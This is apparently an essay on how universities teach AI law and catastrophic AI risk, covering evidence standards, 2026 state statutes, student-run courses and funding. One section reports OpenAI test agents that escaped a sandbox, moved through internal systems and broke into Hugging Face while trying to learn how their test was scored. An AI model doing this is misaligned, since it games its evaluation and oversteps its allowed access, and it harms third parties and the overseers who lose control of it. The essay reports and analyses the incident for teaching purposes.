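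The class could begin with hiring software. An auditor finds that it selects 30 of every 100 white applicants and 21 of every 100 Black applicants, so the rate for Black applicants is 70% of the rate for white applicants. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below 80% of the highest group's is generally evidence of adverse impact. Students then discuss whether the employer or the software maker should have caught the problem. *Mobley v. Workday* raises a similar issue, because the applicant sued the maker.

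The class then applies the same rules to a frontier AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor asks 100 people with no training to plan a harmless laboratory task that calls for similar skills, and lets half of them use the model. Four succeed with the model and one without it. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the auditor can't say whether the model is safe. Students have to decide whether the law should let the company release it anyway.

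| Question | Hiring software | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor measure? | How often the software selects people from each group | Whether novices do better with the model than without it |
| How much evidence is there? | Thousands of real applications | A few tests on harmless substitutes |
| Should the auditor publish everything? | Usually, since applicants can use the results | Perhaps not, since attackers could use them too |
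| What can a court do if the auditor missed a fault? | Compensate the applicants | Very little, if the result is a pandemic |

Liability would work too. Students could debate strict liability, first for a rejected applicant and then for the victims of a dangerous model.

Covering both kinds of harm in shared sessions saves only the time a teacher would have spent repeating the rules. If the rules on auditors take 40 minutes to explain and each example takes 50, two separate classes would need 180 minutes. Teaching the rules once and then both examples would take 140 minutes, which saves 40 but is still too long for one 90-minute class. A teacher who did this for auditing, liability and mandatory disclosure, with the same times for each, would save 120 minutes, or one and a third classes.

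Teaching both examples in one 90-minute class would leave 25 minutes for each, and students would probably learn neither well. A better plan is to spread the shared material over two consecutive classes and use the spare 40 minutes for an exercise, such as drafting the clause that defines when a failed audit blocks a release.

### Attempts to join the two concerns

Academics were trying to reconcile the two concerns before ChatGPT was released. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) describes a dispute between "presentists" and "futurists" and thinks it is the wrong one to have. He would instead distinguish people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity from people who want it to benefit society. Critics of biased software and people worried about superintelligence would then mostly be on the same side.

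Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of issues are connected. For instance, a test that shows why a model rejected a job applicant might also help show whether a more capable model is deceiving its operators.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose borrowing the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people settle on a practical decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, two legislators might vote for the same audit law, one to protect job applicants and the other to catch models that help with weapons. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stix and Maas accept that real disagreements exist but don't think they divide neatly into near-term and long-term camps.

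This kind of agreement is easier to reach on a principle than on a budget. If the state can pay for 20 auditors, the two legislators have to decide how many will inspect hiring software and how many will test frontier models, and their reasons for agreeing will affect that decision. Students could act out the negotiation after the shared class on auditing.

In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher wanted people to separate evaluating a particular risk from the politics of risk. A technology executive might warn about extinction to avoid regulation, and the warning could still be correct. In class, this would mean discussing the executive's evidence separately from their interests.

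Other writers argue that the two kinds of harm are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harm from existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods destroyed trust in health officials, a government would find it harder to contain a deadly pandemic, even if AI had nothing to do with the pathogen.

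The usual view is that an existential catastrophe from AI would be a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system overpowering humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, adds an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller ethical and social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. A democracy might survive mass surveillance, faked news or the loss of millions of jobs if they came one at a time, but collapse if all three came together. If this is right, a class on surveillance also teaches students about one way an existential catastrophe could happen.

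The accumulative view is a good reason to connect topics across a term, but a poor basis for deciding how many hours each should get. Nobody knows where the threshold is, or which harms push society towards it. Biased hiring software is unjust even if it has no effect on humanity's survival, and most cases probably have none. Relabelling every class on discrimination as a class on existential risk would increase the hours counted towards catastrophic risk without adding any teaching about weapons.

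### Remedies that conflict

The main objection to bridging the two concerns is that it can hide real differences over values and remedies. Swoboda and colleagues concede part of this, though they reject most of the claim that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. Their example is removing bias and toxic language from a model's training data. People focused on current risks might make this a priority, but on some accounts of existential risk it would be ineffective, so a developer with a limited budget would have to choose which risks to address.

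Some remedies for one harm make the other worse. A company that reads its users' conversations with a chatbot might catch someone planning a biological attack, but it would also read about millions of people's illnesses and divorces. Publishing a model for anyone to download lets outside researchers study its biases but also lets anyone remove its safeguards. A class that moves from hiring software to weapons without discussing these conflicts could leave students thinking that more oversight always helps with both.

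The difference in values can be harder to resolve. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but objects to treating them as the most important. The worry is that wealthy people in the global North minimise future suffering while ignoring what people elsewhere already endure. Better audits wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about whose suffering should come first.

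Teachers can deal with this by covering both kinds of harm in the same class only where the law overlaps. Auditing and liability are good topics for shared classes, but anti-discrimination law and limits on access to dangerous biological data need separate ones. At least one shared class should cover a remedy that brings the two aims into conflict. Students could draft a rule on when an AI company may read private conversations to look for weapons plans, then decide whether they would accept the same rule for the chatbot that handles their own medical questions.

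## Whether there is enough evidence and law to teach

Students can draft a rule about searching private conversations for weapons plans even if no chatbot has ever helped anyone build a weapon. A sceptic would say that this is what is wrong with the subject. Law students learn from real disputes and binding statutes, and policy students learn from measured programmes, but on this view a class on catastrophic risk has only predictions to work with.

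The complaint that there is too little law to teach was fair in early 2023 but is now mostly out of date. The complaint that there is too little evidence is still partly fair, although the events of 2026 have weakened it. Researchers also disagree about how much evidence a government should want before it regulates AI at all.

### How much evidence a law needs

On September 24, 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They say that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because a major law written without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

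This doesn't rule out catastrophic risk as a subject. Bommasani and colleagues want studies of everything from discrimination and scams to biosecurity and "extreme risks", and they expect much more powerful and risky models soon. They also propose a blueprint that matches possible future conditions to policy responses. With such a blueprint, two officials who disagree about whether AI will ever make large cyberattacks easy could agree now on what to do if a test shows that it does.

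In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding too much evidence first can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. A good record can also be misleading, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation.

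Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Poor scientific understanding can be a reason to delay the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had only one fully in place, a government AI institute, while the EU had nine.

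Much of this is compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues wrote. They also favour more transparency and suggest a registry for capable models. Their high standard applies to highly committal policy, and a duty to register a model commits a government to very little. The two groups disagree mainly about timing. Bommasani and colleagues want more study of which models a disclosure rule should cover, and they see no solid evidence for the compute thresholds governments have chosen. Casper and colleagues would accept a rough threshold now, because a badly placed one would mostly mean extra paperwork for some companies.

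Casper and colleagues seem right about registration but are less convincing about the more demanding items on their list. They respond to the worry about cost partly by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do risk assessments, which does little to address the cost to a smaller developer that hasn't. They also criticise the 2024 statement for leaving out the industry ties of five of its authors, one of them a vice president at Meta. Students should know about those ties, but they still have to answer the statement's argument.

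A strict demand for evidence can also exclude present-day harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford, who said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. An instructor who leaves out loss of control because the evidence is thin should be ready to apply the same standard to every other topic on the syllabus.

Neither group discusses teaching, but it is fairly easy to infer what each would assign. An instructor following Bommasani and colleagues would assign experiments that compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Students would then write one row of the blueprint, such as what a government should do if novices are twice as likely to succeed with the model.

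An instructor who followed Casper and colleagues would assign disclosure laws and company documents. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Ford lost partly because of its internal communications about a danger, and advice to companies to avoid putting such things in writing. Students could discuss whether a legal duty to document risks would stop companies from leaving dangers unrecorded. They could also update the February 2025 count of process rules. To study who supplies regulators with evidence, the class could read *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines how the evidence in public comments on federal AI policy varies with the organisations that submit them.

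### Binding law in early 2023 and now

In early 2023, an instructor planning a class on catastrophic AI risk could assign almost no law written specifically about it. The EU's AI Act was still a draft, and no American statute dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Students could read general law, such as negligence, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the federal ban on biological weapons. China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, but those concern different problems. There was also little scholarship. Arbel, Tokson and Lin wrote in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that legal scholars had so far offered little on how to regulate AI as a technology, and that computer scientists had dominated the discussion.

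By December 2026 a class could read three state statutes and a European regulation.

| Law | A duty that students could apply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers report safety incidents to the state | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
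| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor checks each year that the developer complies with its safeguards | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models protect them against cyberattack | Applies since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The statute also requires those developers to follow the framework they publish. If one of them promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons before its employees used it, then skipped the test to meet a deadline, students would have a breach to argue about because California's attorney general could seek a fine. Under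 a voluntary framework, the company would face little more than bad publicity.

The two states' reporting rules are useful to compare in class. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, and New York gives 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred. If a developer discovered and confirmed an incident on July 21, its report would be due by August 5 in California and by July 24 in New York. Students could discuss what a company can usefully report after three days, when it may not yet know what its model did.

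Illinois's audits have the same weakness as compliance training, because a developer can faithfully follow a bad plan. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour unless other tools back them up. Her group also warns, in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), that the industry's audit proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A class that uses auditing to teach both kinds of harm could ask students to draft an amendment extending the Illinois law to hiring software.

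Some of this law may not last. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make rules on testing and auditing AI models uniform across the country, but states could still regulate discrimination, employment and harms to children. The bill threatens state statutes on catastrophic risk more than those on present-day harms. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a provision that would override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December.

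Statutes on present-day harms are changing too. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that Colorado has replaced its AI Act with a narrower law on automated decisions. George Mason students read the original act in spring 2026. An instructor who taught only settled text would have to omit much of AI law on both kinds of harm.

A statute doesn't show that the danger it addresses is real. Legislators can be wrong about a risk, and the companies they regulate can influence what they write. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. A sceptical student could cite SB 53 as an example of a law that solves no existing problem.

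### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safety filters that normally block hacking and was running the models in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet except for a tool that installed software packages. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the tool, used it to break out, and moved through OpenAI's research systems to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using a malicious dataset that ran code when the company's systems processed it. They collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

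Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI learned of the problem only after that disclosure, and announced on July 21 that the attackers were its own models. According to early accounts, the models were looking for the answers to their test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. By its count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

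This can be read as a loss of control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls it an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", because the agents reached another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. But it also points out that the models' weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI still controlled the machines the agents ran on, and failed to stop them for days because it hadn't noticed them.

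The other reading is that OpenAI had an ordinary security failure, in which people chose to remove the filters, left a way out of the sandbox and didn't watch it closely enough. OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", and Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reports that many observers took the phrase as an attempt to blame the AI for decisions that executives and engineers had made. Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, published on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. An incident at Anthropic also fits this reading. The company disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported.

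Both readings can be true. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Better sandboxes would help contain agents, but a developer that wants to release them onto the internet also has to keep them from launching attacks nobody asked for.

The attack makes it hard to call loss of control purely hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems couldn't yet escape control, but that was before the July agents combined several of the abilities needed to do so, including finding unknown flaws and moving between systems unnoticed. An instructor who still relies on that judgement should at least assign reading on the attack beside it. The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to complete the test that OpenAI had set them, though by means it had forbidden, and they don't seem to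 have tried to preserve themselves or gain power.

### What students could argue about the attack

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI would be liable for the attack on Hugging Face, which makes the attack good classroom material. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, starts with a human employee who breaks into another company to cheat on an internal exercise. The employer would be liable even if it had hired and trained the employee carefully. An AI agent isn't an employee and has no legal duties, so that rule doesn't apply. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended any.

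Hugging Face would therefore have to prove negligence, which Weil thinks could be quite difficult, since removing the filters may have been a reasonable way to test the models. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* argues, however, that switching off safety filters in an environment that couldn't contain the models begins to look like a failure of reasonable care. Two teams of students could argue these positions from the same facts.

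Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Harvard Law School lecturer Jordi Weinstock suggests in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that courts could borrow from the law on dog owners. Weil prefers the stricter rules for people who keep wild animals.

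The frontier AI statutes do not clearly cover the attack. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one seems to have been hurt. It is also reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but not if this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking, so students would have to decide whether that exclusion applies and whether the agents deceived anyone. One of the models involved was unreleased, so students would also have to decide whether the EU's cybersecurity duty applies to a model that a company has tested but not released.

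Other duties apply much as they did before. After a personal data breach, a company has to consider the same UK and EU notification rules whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. A privacy law class could therefore teach the attack without mentioning catastrophic risk.

The objection about speculation has a counterpart in court. Kang (2026) asks whether anyone could sue to stop AI companies before a disaster, given that their own executives increasingly describe the technology as an existential threat. In federal court, a claimant who fears a future injury generally has to show that it is imminent or that there is a substantial risk of it. Students who have debated whether catastrophic risk is too speculative to teach could then debate whether it meets this legal standard. The standards for teaching and suing differ, since a judge can dismiss a case for lack of an imminent injury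 without deciding that the danger isn't real.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on weapons uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an experiment published in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. The comparison between the groups comes close to measuring marginal risk as Bommasani and colleagues define it.

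The primary endpoint, the main result the researchers had chosen in advance to measure, was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of those differences was significant either.

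So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from the completion rates puts the effect of AI between a drop of about nine percentage points and a gain of six. A six-point gain would have nearly doubled the completion rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones came out in 2026. The participants were novices, so the trial can't show what AI would do for a trained biologist. It also didn't test getting restricted materials or avoiding the police, because the tasks were harmless.

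The trial undermines a confident claim that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into weapon makers, but it doesn't prove that chatbots are harmless. Its disappointing result isn't a good reason for an instructor to leave it out. The trial supports a duty to repeat such tests with newer models, which is the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues want. Students with no scientific training could still learn from it why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference", and a legislator who confuses the two could write a law that is too strict or too lax.

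### Autumn 2026

Universities took up the July attack quickly, mostly at events. On September 11, the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, which trains many future policy officials, held a panel on what AI governance demands right now (Hendrix, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). The panel included Amba Kak, who had spoken for the skeptics at the Berkman Klein Center a year earlier. In November, Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum discussed what the attack reveals about how government should respond (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026).

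A forum can reach students who would never choose an AI course, but they don't have to do the reading or pass an exam. No public syllabus for autumn 2026 seems to assign the Hugging Face attack. That is weak evidence of neglect, because many instructors would have chosen their readings before OpenAI's announcement on July 21. Colarusso started his Suffolk course on August 24 and describes its website as a living document, so he could have added a bill on AI agents during the term.

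Textbooks take longer to change. In *Teaching AI Law* (Solove 2026), two law professors explain how they organised their material. Margot Kaminski's casebook has parts on automated decisions, physical harms, generative AI and data privacy, and a last part on regulating AI as a whole. Her examples of physical harm are self-driving cars and medical devices. Margaret Hu divides the field into theory, regulatory frameworks, public law, private law and the future of AI law and policy. Neither lists catastrophic risk as a separate part, though SB 53 could go under Kaminski's last part or Hu's part on regulatory frameworks.

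Even a programme devoted to AI safety can make statutes optional reading. MIT's *Week 7*, the reading list on governance and liability, listed SB 53 as recommended reading in May 2026. All five core readings were articles or reports about regulation.

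## Student-run courses, outside money and who sets the agenda

MIT's reading list on liability comes from a non-credit programme on AI safety. Student groups at Brown and Harvard run similar programmes on AI policy, and BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs free online courses that anyone can apply for. Most of this teaching is about catastrophic risk, so a count of official syllabi would understate how much time students spend on the subject.

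Critics say donors who fear human extinction from AI have funded much of the campus interest in catastrophic risk. AI companies also employ some university teachers and guest lecturers, which raises a similar question about whether money influences what they teach.

### Courses outside the credit system

For fall 2025, the Brown AI Safety Team (2025) planned eight two-hour sessions on AI policy. Students would spend about half of each session reading and the other half in discussion, with no homework. The organisers told them that the programme focused on "safety and catastrophic risk prevention" and aimed to equip them to begin a career in AI safety. After two introductory sessions, the topics were the risks of advanced AI, safety standards, policy tools, control over computing power, regulation in the US and abroad, and finally careers.

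Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, AISST (2025), drafted a policy fellowship for that summer with a similar start. The week on risks assigned parts of the 2024 interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*: seven pages on malicious use, three on loss of control, and six on jobs, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI. It skipped the report's sections on bias and privacy. The following week covered some law, with 16 pages on the powers US agencies already have over frontier models.

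MIT's students study technical safety until week 7, which covers liability, computing power and export controls. None of its 33 readings mentions discrimination or privacy in the title.

BlueDot Impact's AI governance course has changed since 2023, though its subject has changed less. In *AI Governance (2023)*, students began with machine learning and catastrophic risks, then moved on to standards, international agreements, other proposals and careers. They studied a plan for a "cautious coalition" of countries to get ahead in AI, partly through export controls, and use the lead to reduce risks. The current version, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours, including reading. According to the outline in BlueDot's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, the course now covers power concentration and includes an exercise called "Argue it out (with yourself)", and students consider when, if ever,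 anyone should slow frontier development.

The Brown programme follows nearly the same order as BlueDot's 2023 course, from machine learning to careers. Brown's students may have borrowed the outline, though they don't say so. Borrowing would make sense for undergraduates with little time, but it would also let a few curriculum writers decide what students discuss on many campuses.

Credit courses tend to include more ordinary law. Students in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Governance* compare privacy statutes with AI statutes, and privacy risk assessments with AI risk assessments. At Purdue, *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI* (Schiff and Shankar, 2026) covers how technology policy affects organisations and how organisations govern their own AI. BlueDot tells applicants that its course is not about corporate compliance.

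| Course | Time | Main topics | Discrimination and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown AI Safety Team | 8 sessions, 16 hours | Risks, safety standards, computing power, regulation, careers | None by title |
| BlueDot Impact, current version | 6 units, 40 hours with reading | Testing of models, rival proposals, power concentration, careers | None by title |
| Stanford, for credit | 20 lectures, 30 hours | Law, chips, jobs, security, company policies, existential risk | One lecture each |
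| George Mason, for credit (2026) | 13 classes, 26 hours | Intellectual property, security, war, regulation | Part of three classes on harms |

A student who took only the Brown programme might be able to criticise a compute threshold but not tell a rejected job applicant which law to use. That gap matters less in a voluntary course with a stated focus than in a law school's only course on AI. The programme could also improve the balance for a student whose credit courses never mention weapons. The recruitment objection to Frazier's template applies more strongly here, since Brown's organisers say they want to start students on careers in the field. But students know this before they join, and they can leave without losing a grade.

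### A seminar for newcomers

Cecil Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* sets out a 12-week course that assumes no background in computing or law. The first class covers what a computer is. Abungu tells participants who haven't studied law that the policy reasoning will matter much more than legal technicalities, and asks everyone to read the texts before getting an AI summary. The last three weeks cover how to choose a research question, review the evidence and publish the results.

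Abungu starts from the premise that AI could pose catastrophic risks, but in week 3 he also asks whether people overstate them. The required readings don't help much with that question. They are a paper on why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals, part of a British government paper on frontier risks, and a list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. A more sceptical discussion between Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell is optional.

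His seminar covers more present-day law than the student programmes do. In week 8, participants weigh a regulator's need to inspect training data against privacy and trade secrets. For the class on liability, they read about *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares for bereaved relatives and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. The case suits newcomers because they can understand it without accepting a forecast. Discrimination has no week of its own, though Abungu lists fairness as a question for the whole course.

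### What students ask for

The most direct evidence of student demand comes from Harvard. For the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) sent questions to every undergraduate in April 2024. They received 326 responses and kept the 273 that passed a reading-comprehension check. About 55% of these students wished Harvard had more classes on the future impact of generative AI. About 40% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, which the survey quoted word for word.

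The question about classes didn't mention catastrophe, so a student worried about finding work could have said yes to it. Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students an open question about their biggest concerns with generative AI and sorted 134 answers by hand. The answers suggest that many students were worried about finding work.

| Concern | Answers |
|---|---|
| Job loss | 44 |
| Overreliance on AI | 17 |
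| Misinformation | 16 |
| Misuse | 13 |
| Inequality | 11 |
| Extinction | 9 |
| Bias | 3 |
| Other | 21 |

Extinction and bias together made up 9% of the answers. Some of the misuse answers were also about catastrophe, since the paper's example of misuse is AI weaponry. Even so, a dean would be reading too much into the 55% by taking it as a call for classes on either loss of control or discrimination.

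Fewer than one in 20 of Harvard's roughly 7,000 undergraduates responded to the survey, and computer science students were overrepresented. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the extinction statement. Two of the four co-authors belonged to AISST, which runs the policy fellowship. The co-authors recommend courses on jobs, democracy and existential risk, a broader list than AISST's programme covers.

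Newer surveys measure students' worry about AI better than their demand for courses on it. In *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), engineering students put the probability of catastrophic consequences from AI at 46.7% on average, but few seem to have held that view, because the answers clustered around 21% and 61%. Students this divided would have plenty to argue about in a class, but their estimates are not evidence that they asked for one.

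The survey at Harvard's public event in March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, included only four undergraduates. One of its two co-authors, Nate Soares, was the speaker. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine gave a higher estimate of the risk after about an hour, and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. If newcomers respond to a first course the same way, the choice of who teaches it matters a lot. But Soares and his co-author didn't check whether the change lasted, and some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

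Law students have reported a different gap, in their preparation for using AI in practice. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Student Pulse Survey 2026* (2026) covered 1,874 US law students in April 2026. ABA Journal's *Students say law school isn't prepping them to use AI in practice* (2026) reports that only 30% of the third-year respondents thought their school was preparing them for this. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, so it benefits if schools train more people to use them. Nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of law or public policy students whether they want more teaching on catastrophic risk.

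Student journalists also differ in what they ask for. The Brown Daily Herald's editorial board, in *Brown must foster AI literacy* (2025), called for a special designation for courses that use AI and teach about it, and for AI modules at first-year orientation. A writer at The Signal (2026), the College of New Jersey's paper, warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and told readers to contact their representatives, which is a call for political action more than for a class.

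Trang-Linh Nguyen, in *The AI Question Amherst Cannot Afford to Ignore*, comes closest to asking for more teaching on the subject. She lists extreme power concentration and AI-assisted biological disasters among the risks, and tells fellow students to push their professors and bring AI governance into seminars. She also wants people trained in the humanities to take part in decisions about AI, which would otherwise be left to those who build it. Nguyen co-leads AI Safety at Amherst, and her article ends with an invitation to apply for its fellowship. Student articles from 2025 and 2026 that ask for less teaching on catastrophic risk are hard to find, but that may only be because students who find the subject silly don't write about it.

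### Open Philanthropy and Stanford

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post reported on how interest in AI catastrophe had grown at Stanford. Her article, which the Anchorage Daily News ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), centred on Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. She reported that it had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing a workforce to counter rogue AI, including more than $1.5 million for the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. Steve Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who has studied nuclear war and climate change, launched the initiative. A fellowship for student organisers paid up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for a group's expenses.

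Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Tiku that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists said the movement drew attention away from racist mortgage algorithms and from models trained on artists' work without payment.

A narrower and more serious criticism is that student groups can leave out experts who may disagree with them. Gabriel Mukobi, who organised Stanford's student alignment group, wrote in his plan that it would avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors", the people most likely to tell his recruits they were wrong. His group also led a seminar that counted for course credit, so a student-run course can become part of the curriculum. Edwards had a related worry that members used online forums as a kind of peer review, which left out academic experts.

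The people Tiku interviewed responded to the criticism in different ways. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said algorithmic racism deserved a robust response but came from the same root problem as the larger risks, which others had neglected as speculative. Luby said people could have genuine concerns without adopting effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding. Mukobi said he understood why some people called the movement cultish. Edwards still thought climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI, but because of ChatGPT he had come to believe there should be room to think about AI safety. He added that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment as a regular Stanford class, without students or outside experts in charge.

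An Open Philanthropy employee disputed the impression the figures gave, in a comment on *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee wrote that under 5% of the half billion dollars, or less than $25 million over eight years, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The $80,000 was for someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city. A typical group spent about $7,500: $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books, $200 on digital services and $3,000 on a retreat.

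These corrections make the operation look smaller, but they don't show that it had no influence. A group with $7,500 can buy food for a reading group every week, while a law student who wants to discuss housing discrimination might have to pay for the food herself. Open Philanthropy also wanted influence. Levine's defence was that these risks got too little attention, so it would be odd for the foundation to deny that it was trying to draw more attention to them.

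It is much less clear how much of the interest depended on the money. Edwards noticed that some students cared about rogue AI after he began developing his course in 2018, well before the organiser fellowship existed. Mukobi's group grew while ChatGPT was in the news every week. Tiku's article is about Stanford undergraduates and computer scientists and contains no evidence about law schools. The clearest link between law schools and this movement is Frazier's thanks to the Legal Priorities Project for encouraging his template.

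### Company money and company employees

Technology companies have also paid for work on present-day harms. In 2019, Facebook announced $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. It is natural to suspect that a company prefers research on bias that its engineers can fix to research on whether it should sell the product at all. Gebru's departure from Google in 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, gives that suspicion some support. She says the company fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. A critic who thinks that Open Philanthropy's grants taint teaching on extinction should be equally suspicious of Facebook's gift.

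Outside money can also reach a university through its trustees and investments. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford's big AI bet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had recently joined the board of trustees, alongside partners from several venture capital firms. Private equity, mainly venture capital and growth funds, made up about $21.6 billion of the university's $60.1 billion in investments. The article is about what an AI bust would do to Stanford's finances, and it offers little evidence that these ties affect what professors assign. Persily and colleagues taught two lectures with antitrust readings at Stanford.

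An instructor who works for an AI company has a more direct conflict of interest. Boaz Barak (2025) states in *AI Safety*, the syllabus for a Harvard computer science course, that he also works at OpenAI, and puts the disclosure under a heading in capitals. He tells students that the course will discuss several companies' models and that they can take concerns to him, his staff or the school's administration. He also says he would consider it a success if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

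Barak's disclosure is clear, but it covers only his own job. His schedule lists ten guest lecturers, eight of whom worked for AI companies: four at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study AI safety. The only guest listed for the class on economic impacts was OpenAI's chief economist, although a student's comment suggests at least one other economist spoke. Students also received OpenAI credits, which his disclosure leaves out.

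Harvard (2025) collected evaluations from 44 of the 65 students. Two-thirds of those who rated the course overall called it excellent, and 27 of 29 said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. One student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and left too little time to question the guests. The student also thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. The high ratings don't refute the complaint, because students new to a field can't easily tell which critics they haven't heard. Another student still thought of AI as a normal technology after taking the course.

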